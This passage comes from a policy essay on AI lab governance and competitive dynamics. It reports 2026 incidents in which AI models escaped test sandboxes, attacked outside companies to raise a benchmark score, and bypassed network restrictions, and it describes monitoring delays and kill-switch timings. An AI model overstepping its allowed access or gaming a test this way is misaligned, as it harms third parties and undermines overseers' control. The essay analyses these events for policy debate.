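Rivals can't always expand. If the second lab were already using every chip it could get and could make no more than 32, total output would fall to 52, and most of the first lab's cut would remain. A chip shortage could therefore keep rivals from fully offsetting a careful lab's cut for a while. But a lab that cuts its output also needs fewer chips, and its cloud provider can rent the spare ones to someone else.

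Cournot's model of a market describes reasonably well how much AI people use. But many of the worst fears are about a single event, when a lab first builds a system that can do something catastrophic, and its timing depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leading lab would build a system of a given capability in month 10 and its closest rival would build one in month 13. If the leader pauses for two months, it builds the system in month 12, a delay of two months. If it pauses for six, the rival builds it first in month 13, so the delay is only three months and the leader has lost its lead. In general, a leader with a lead of g months that pauses for d months delays the frontier by at most the smaller of g and d. The delay could be shorter if the rival speeds up when it sees a chance to win.

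Among the top labs, g is very small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. As of October 23, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released six weeks before Argon became public. Anthropic then moved ahead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11). By November 26, OpenAI was level with Anthropic again, according to a scoreboard in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic's lead had lasted a few weeks, so pausing for a year at that moment would have delayed the public frontier by a few weeks.

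If all the leading labs paused together, the next rivals would be the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on November 4. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

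The gap varies somewhat by measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of every model from OpenAI and Google.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which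 GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each.

These figures all compare public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A lab whose unreleased model is far ahead of its rivals' unreleased models would have more room to pause than we would estimate from the public scores.

### Followers who depend on the leader

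The rule about g and d assumes that followers advance at the same speed whatever the leader does. But some followers rely on the leader's work. They can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers (distillation), read the leader's papers, hire its staff or steal its methods.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that American labs are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American labs halted, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. For example, China would take twelve months to close a six-month gap if having nothing to copy halved its speed.

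The group also argues that a pause could leave the United States with a larger lead later by giving American labs time to improve their security. The labs cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a very capable model soon after a lab built it.

How much a pause slows followers depends on what the leader stops doing. If a lab stops training new models but goes on selling its best one, followers can keep distilling that model. If it keeps a new model to itself, they can't copy it, but the lab can still use it to speed up its own research. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed roughly the reverse in a post that Willison (2026) quoted: the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should be free to. The frontier would probably still advance, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, though Howard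 argued that it would stand still by definition. His larger aim was to stop the leader from gaining too much power, and he did not want to slow AI down.

The table shows the longest delay that different groups of labs could achieve, using the figures above.

| Who stops | Who carries on | Longest delay to the public frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI alone | The other one | A few weeks at most |
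| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind | About six weeks, on October's scores |
| All makers of closed models | Makers of open-weight models | About three months in general ability, six to seven in cybersecurity |
| All American labs | Chinese labs | About a year, if followers lose the leader's help |

Insulating one lab from shareholders can achieve only the delay in the top row, unless several rivals are also insulated and their controllers all make the same choice.

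### Cutting corners to stay ahead

A close race also affects how carefully a lab works. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

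The teams also differ in "enmity", which is how much they mind another team winning. It ranges from 0, where a rival's safe AI is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same level of safety. To calculate that level, multiply the number of teams by their enmity and divide the range of possible capabilities by the result, up to a maximum of 1. Making its AI safer benefits a team only if it wins, which becomes less likely with each added competitor. It also slows the team down, making it more likely to lose, and losing is worse when enmity is high. With a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, five teams choose 0.4 and two teams choose complete safety. A wider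 range of capabilities also makes everyone safer, because the winner then depends more on skill and less on haste.

When the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could then win by choosing a level slightly under 0.3. A follower with an enmity of 1 would do so, because it places no value on the leader's victory and would gain a nearly 30% chance of winning safely. A follower with an enmity of 0.25 would value the leader's victory at three-quarters of 0.4, which is also 0.3, so it would gain nothing by lowering its safety to overtake. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the follower's enmity without giving the follower a reason to overtake. That level is 0.4 when the follower's enmity is 0.25, but only 0.1 when it is 1.

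That formula doesn't include the leader's motives. Trustees who cared only about humanity would still have to limit their caution, or a hostile rival would overtake them with a less safe system. In this version of the race, insulating the leader achieves little, and putting people who care less about losing in charge of the second-place lab would achieve more.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, a capability range of 1 and an enmity of 1 (meaning a rival's win is as bad as a disaster), the chance of disaster is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It averages about 67% when every team's capability is known to all. Public rankings such as Epoch's, which show labs how they compare almost weekly, could have a similar effect. Extra teams don't always add to the danger. When teams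 know only their own capability and hardly mind losing, five can be safer than two, because the best of five is likely to be more capable and can take more care and still win.

The race in the model happens once and has one winner, whereas real labs release new AI systems every few months, can recover after falling behind, and learn from one another's accidents. Nobody has measured how much safety a lab gives up to release a month sooner, either. The percentages therefore illustrate the direction of an effect and are not forecasts.

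### Controllers who want to be first

Research from the 1980s on strategic delegation gives a reason to doubt that insulation must reduce the pressure to win, even though it removes the people who profit from winning. Strategic delegation means handing decisions to someone whose goals differ from your own because of how rivals will react. John Vickers (1985) and then Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) used it to explain why an owner who wants profit might hire a manager who also cares about sales.

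In the earlier example, two labs make 30 units each. Now the owners of one lab hand control to a manager who values every unit at 22.5 more than the money it brings in. The manager raises output to 45, which lowers the price, so the rival's best response is to cut its own output to 22.5. The first lab earns 1,012.5, up from the 900 it earned when its manager cared only about profit. Its owners gain because the rival knows that the manager will keep output high.

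If both sets of owners do this, the advantage disappears. Each does best by offering a bonus of 18 per unit, and each lab then makes 36 units and earns only 648. Total output is 20% higher than if both managers cared only about profit.

A controller who believes the world will be better off if this lab gets there first will race harder than a profit-maximiser, even without a bonus, because they value output or a place at the frontier beyond what it earns. A controller with the opposite values behaves like the cautious trustees in the first example. A controller who thought each unit of output did 15 of harm that the accounts left out would cut output to 20, and the rival would expand to 35.

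Delegation only influences rivals who can see it and believe it will last. Few commitments are more visible or durable than a founder's permanent majority of the votes. A company that hoped to discourage Meta by spending heavily on data centres would know that Meta's other shareholders could not make Zuckerberg give up.

Anthropic's chief executive has given reasons other than profit for wanting to be ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks a safety-minded company has more influence over the industry when it leads. He acknowledges that this conflicts with caution, because being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A purely commercial shareholder would have no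 reason to make such sacrifices and would want the lead only for profit.

### When rivals follow

Rivals sometimes match a company's restraint instead of taking advantage of it. In some markets companies compete by setting prices, and when one raises its price, the others profit by raising theirs. Fershtman and Judd showed that owners in such a market want managers who compete less aggressively, because rivals will then do the same.

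Some labs may cut their testing only because they fear that a competitor is about to release something. Such a lab could test for longer if the competitor slowed down. Suppose a leader adds four weeks of testing to each model and five rivals each respond by adding one. Together they add nine weeks, more than twice what the leader added alone. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about countries. It thinks China might slow down if the United States did, because China also wants AI development to be safe.

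Amodei's "race to the top", a theory of how good practice spreads, is the best-known argument of this kind. A lab publishes a safety method and others adopt it. It also publishes a detailed analysis of risks, which helps the public and governments ask better questions of every lab. Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

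This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and labs compete hard for them. But the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits if people believe it. No one can observe what the other labs would have done without Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares at the time. He doubts that the industry can police itself.

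The race to the top also works better for precautions that are cheap to copy than for delays. A lab can copy a published testing method for little more than the cost of running it, and may gain staff and customers by doing so. Copying a six-month delay costs six months of sales, and the staff it attracts may not make up for that. The idea therefore supports the modest case for insulation, that a careful lab can raise safety standards across the industry, much better than it supports the claim that insulation would slow the industry down.

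### The June essay and the July letter

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors. According to Quartz, they wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development while research and institutions caught up. But they argued that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation they thought was missing. The short gaps between the top labs support the claim that the front-runner would change. Clark and Favaro also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up.

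Clark and Favaro wrote that a worthwhile pause would require several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same terms and be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also need to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. They compared the problem with nuclear arms control and thought it harder in one respect, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anyone who secretly continued "could inherit the lead". Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

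In late July, more than 1,200 people who work at AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

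The signatories said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. People inside the labs therefore seem to believe that if one lab slowed down, rivals would make most of the progress it gave up, and they are in a good position to judge. The belief is also convenient for them, because it lets a lab support a slowdown in principle while carrying on in the meantime.

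### Why an agreement is hard

In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each does better still by cheating. Suppose the two labs in Cournot's market agree to make 22.5 units each instead of 30. The price rises from 40 to 55, and each lab earns 1,012.5 instead of 900. If one then cheats and makes 33.75, it earns about 1,139 and the other earns about 759.

The labs' shareholders would gain from an agreement to slow down if every lab kept it. A binding slowdown therefore doesn't depend on insulating labs from shareholders, and investors who would punish one lab for slowing alone might welcome a deal that covered every lab. But customers would pay more and get less, which is why such agreements are suspect under competition law.

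Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why an agreement between labs to pause could break American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, under the "rule of reason". But they normally treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves, or "per se", without this weighing. These include agreements to limit output, and an agreement to pause is, in form, one of them.

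Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, independent testers examine new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. A formal agreement among the labs carries the most risk. The scheme is easier to defend if each lab instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when to call a pause, though one lab's failed test still reduces another's output. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

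Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause aimed at catastrophic risks to people who aren't party to any sale. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government did not.

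Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown could raise the labs' profits even if it did nothing for safety. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He would prefer either guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on when courts should weigh a safety agreement's benefits, or a narrow arrangement with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

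A statute is the simplest legal answer, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead suggests that Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, though he thinks it is unlikely to do so soon. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project suggests rules that would leave the labs' income largely intact. In one version, each lab would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for building more capable models.

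Such a law would apply equally to an insulated lab and its shareholder-controlled rivals, so a careful lab could slow down without losing its place to a domestic competitor. It would not apply to labs abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could hold back for about a year before China caught up, and the group would want American labs to speed up again before then.

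## What insulated AI labs have done under pressure

Until a law makes every lab slow down together, restraint depends on the people who control each lab. The fifth premise is that insulation holds up under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading labs with outside controllers, have both come under pressure from their own staff and investors, from models that attacked other companies, and from rivals. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it asked for a similar arrangement and Google refused.

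### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had most of what supporters of insulation ask for. Its directors controlled the business, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he resigned that evening.

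OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

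The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to Stokel-Walker, the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was also a safety problem, because directors can't supervise a company's safety work if they can't rely on what its chief executive tells them.

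This episode is the clearest failure of insulation at any AI lab, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. The directors explained very little in public, so employees had no safety argument to weigh against their jobs and shares. A board that published evidence of a specific danger might have kept some of them on its side. The episode is also weak evidence about whether nonprofit directors are cautious, because according to the official account they were not trying to slow anything down.

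### The attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. It said it needed to raise more money than investors would provide under the old structure, which capped their profits. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they had put in.

OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could go to court to protect its assets. Former employees and other critics urged them to step in. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. In October both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to oppose the restructuring.

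Some of these conditions gave the Foundation its current powers to choose every director and to halt a release. Delaware also required directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI must also warn Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. Investors got rid of the cap on profits.

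OpenAI's nonprofit kept control because two state officials insisted on it, after the nonprofit's own board had proposed giving up control. The officials had the power to insist only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic's trust is a private arrangement under Delaware law, and there is probably no official with similar power to protect it. If the trustees and the company agreed to weaken the trust, the main obstacle would be a vote of Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, whom the trust is meant to restrain.

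### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one still in research, broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing them. They attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Axios reported. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

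In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described several kinds of work it had stopped. It immediately halted research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted each kind after securing it. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It held back its largest planned run for longer, and later said it had restarted that run on August 28.

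On August 7, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before release for models at the "high" level, and during development as well for those at the "critical" level. OpenAI therefore paused the Astra work that did not meet a tougher security standard. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model at the "critical" level that OpenAI planned to release, and that the company would limit who could use it.

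These measures were expensive. OpenAI now has automated systems watch its most capable models during training and testing, and it estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing the monitored work needs. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the measures did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Astra came out in early September, and by late October it shared the top score on Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's best model.

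The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

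In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's model within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under the August procedures, monitors had 30 minutes to raise an alarm and staff had another 30 to investigate before they were expected to pause the job, so a suspicious job could run for an hour. The 35 seconds begin only after someone has noticed a problem and decided to act.

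Both pauses followed an escape, and together they stopped the main training work for less than four weeks. They show that a leading lab will accept a short delay after a frightening incident, but not whether OpenAI would stop for six months over a danger that had not yet materialised. Its written policy leaves that uncertain. When it revised the Preparedness Framework in 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

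### Who ordered the pauses

Management seems to have ordered both pauses. In its August account, OpenAI wrote "we" and did not credit the decision to the Foundation or its Safety and Security Committee. Altman presented the first pause as the company keeping a promise, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety work (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Reports of the second pause also described it as the company's decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees the result. The August procedures put decisions about suspicious activity in a particular training run at a lower level, with the on-call safety, security and research teams.

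The committee may have done more in private. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety practices across all of OpenAI, which would cover training as well as releases. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had made no public comment on the summer's incidents by September 10, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how active or effective it is.

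Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, eleven days before the second pause began. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that developers can act alone, "including slowing development as necessary". An agent had gotten past the company's network controls, which is enough to explain the second pause without his arrival.

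Christiano's appointment strengthens the case for OpenAI's structure in one respect. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, and he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust before he left to work for the US government. None of Anthropic's four trustees in October had a comparable background in AI safety, although the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have.

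Other changes at OpenAI in 2026 suggest the opposite. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Several senior safety staff also left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Nothing suggests that the Foundation tried to prevent any of this.

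### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had the firmest pause commitment of any lab. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it "dialed back that language", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

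The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to issue regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would consider delaying development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that tests were still too crude to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

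The argument about competitors is strong, for the reasons Clark and Favaro gave in June. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The difference was that keeping the promise had come closer to requiring a sacrifice. Time reported that the board, which included directors the trustees had elected, approved the new policy unanimously. The trustees may have objected in private, but their directors did not stop the change.

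Anthropic faced the choice in practice six months later. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests, after testers accidentally gave them internet access. On August 14 it published a 186-page risk report, which said that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if it followed the safeguards set out there. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause. Axios called this a "script flip", since Anthropic had a reputation as the more cautious company. Anthropic's incidents were arguably less serious, because its models had not broken out of an isolated environment. Still, two insulated labs reached opposite conclusions about similar problems in the same month, so insulation alone doesn't predict whether a lab will pause.

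On October 20 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their makers did not intend. In the report, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July, as low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

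Under METR's reasoning, Anthropic's decision not to pause looks defensible in August and less so each month afterwards. If a model is safe chiefly because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, every improvement weakens the case that it is safe. Anthropic deserves some credit for making this criticism possible, because it wrote the report and let an outside group see material that the public could not.

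### Releases that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its model is one of the best examples of a lab giving up an early lead, but the trust had nothing to do with it. Anthropic had not finished setting up the trust, and the trustees did not elect their first director until 2024. The founders acted on their own beliefs. The decision also fit the pattern in which a leader pauses only for as long as it is ahead. Holding back a model is also easier for a company with no product and few customers than for one with billions of dollars in quarterly sales.

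In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra five months later. A restricted release protects the public from some misuse and costs the lab some revenue, but it doesn't slow research, because the lab can keep using the model itself.

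Little is public about the trustees' part in any of these decisions. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them ahead of certain steps involving its most capable models, so they probably knew about Mythos in advance. There is no reported case of the trustees, or the directors they elect, overruling management on a release. The trustees may agree with management, as one would expect when the founders helped choose the first trustees, or they may prefer not to use their power. Nobody has tested whether Anthropic's staff and investors would accept a decision by the trustees that they disliked.

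### Two essays and a prospectus

Investors tried to influence Anthropic's leaders in 2026. Axios cites a report by The Information that some of them wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor told Axios the warnings were credible. Amodei then wrote his strongest warning yet.

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process he thought companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all". He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

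Amodei's commitments were narrower than his warning, since Anthropic promised to take only the first of his plan's three steps on its own. It would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. The second step, agreement on the pace of development, would need the other labs and the government, and the third would need other countries.

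By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that the law require them at every lab, and announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed legislation voluntarily. He still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay is a statement of intent by the chief executive, which is easier to revise than a company policy, and Anthropic has already revised its policy.

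Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company. His main complaint is about its strategy of staying at the frontier to set a good example, which he argues makes its rivals move faster too. He considers the safety standards at the top of this race "woefully inadequate".

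Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, between the two essays. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company committed on its own to the evaluators but to no other pacing step, and it told investors that the core of its business plan was "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Amodei had told the public in September that this process might be too dangerous to pursue at all.

These two positions can be reconciled, since Amodei wants a limit that applies to everyone and intends to keep up until one exists. Lawyers also list every risk they can in a prospectus, because investors can sue over a risk that the company left out. But Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to sacrifice profit for safety. A company that expected to make that sacrifice would have had a legal reason to stress it. The listing left the trust's formal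 powers in place, but it seems to have changed what Anthropic was prepared to emphasise to prospective investors.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014. For years, DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it had lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year and depended on Google to cover the losses. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to build products faster.

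This history partly supports the argument for insulation. DeepMind had been better known for research than for products, and its owner redirected it towards products as soon as a rival threatened the business. A nonprofit structure might have let DeepMind refuse. But it would still have needed someone to pay for its computers, and OpenAI, the rival that started the rush, had a nonprofit structure.

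Since the merger, Google DeepMind has not behaved very differently from the insulated labs. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published the document describing the model's safety tests only weeks later. About 60 British politicians accused it of breaking a promise it had made with other labs at a summit in Seoul. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google DeepMind's head of safety work, Anca Dragan, signed the July letter on pacing alongside leaders of both insulated labs. When OpenAI "blinked first", as Axios put it, neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had announced a pause.

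Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes, so it is not a clear example of a shareholder-controlled company. No leading lab answers only to dispersed shareholders, so insulated labs can only be compared with labs insulated in other ways.

### Law, belief or scrutiny

A lab might hold back because its legal structure allows or forces it to, because its leaders believe the danger is real, or because outsiders are watching. All three factors were present in most of these episodes, so the best way to separate their effects is to look for cases in which one changed and the others stayed the same.

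The legal structure explains little on its own. Anthropic had the same trust when it promised to pause and when it later abandoned that promise. OpenAI's Foundation had its new powers from October 2025, but OpenAI paused training only after its models had attacked other companies. The structure may instead free leaders to act on their own beliefs. Amodei called for a slowdown two months before a stock market listing because he believed in it, and the founders' votes and the trust let him do so without fearing that angry investors would replace him. The same protection also covers leaders who want to move faster, and outsiders can't tell which decisions to speed up an ordinary board would have stopped.

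The leaders' beliefs explain both the delay of the first Claude and a decision Anthropic made in the month it gave up its promise to pause. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, risking a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term the government normally keeps for foreign companies. Its leaders were willing to lose money over how people used their model, but they thought a pause in building better ones was pointless. Leaders' beliefs can lead to restraint in one area and speed in another, and insulation strengthens both effects.

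The best single piece of evidence for outside scrutiny as an explanation is that the attorneys general saved the nonprofit's control. Scrutiny was also heavy in the summer of 2026. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had to put their models through a voluntary federal review. But scrutiny can't fully account for the pauses either. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system, and Anthropic had made a similar disclosure, so Washington was watching all three companies.

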